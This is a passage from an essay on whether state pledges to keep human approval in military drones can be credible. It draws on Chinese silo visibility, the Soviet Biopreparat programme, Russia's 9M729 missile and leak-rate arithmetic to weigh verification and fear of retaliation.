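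China's promise was credible mostly because its forces were visible. A rival could watch the silo fields spread over many months and prepare, even without knowing what China intended. Visibility is less useful when the forbidden activity looks like a permitted one, as it did at Biopreparat, or when a state can switch to it in seconds. Even a new missile can be disputed for years, as Russia's 9M729 was. Visibility would do little to make a promise about drones credible unless their owners make the approval step a physical part that takes time to remove.

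Leaks exposed the Soviet biological programme, but slowly. If 30,000 people worked in it for 14 years before one of them told the West, that is one leak per 420,000 person-years. If 200 programmers knew about a secret autonomous mode and leaked at the same rate, the secret would last about 2,100 years on average. This comparison is rough because it relies on a single defection from a country that few people could leave, and many of Biopreparat's staff knew little about its purpose. Secrecy would also become much harder once the army used the mode, because thousands of drone crews might notice that their drones no longer required approval.

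These cases offer surprisingly little evidence that *fear of a reciprocal breach* kept states to their pledges. The Soviet Union broke its pledge even though the United States might have resumed making biological weapons, and the United States did not resume when it learned of the breach. Fear of nuclear retaliation may well have prevented first use, but it would have done so without any pledge. Reciprocity probably helped most in 1991, when each side's withdrawals made the other's easier to defend at home.

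The threat of retaliation might be more effective with drones, since an enemy could switch off its own human approval overnight instead of rebuilding a weapons programme over several years. But an army has reason to fear retaliation only if the enemy is likely to notice the violation. The lack of inspections therefore matters more for drones than it did for lasers, where doctors could have found evidence of a violation.
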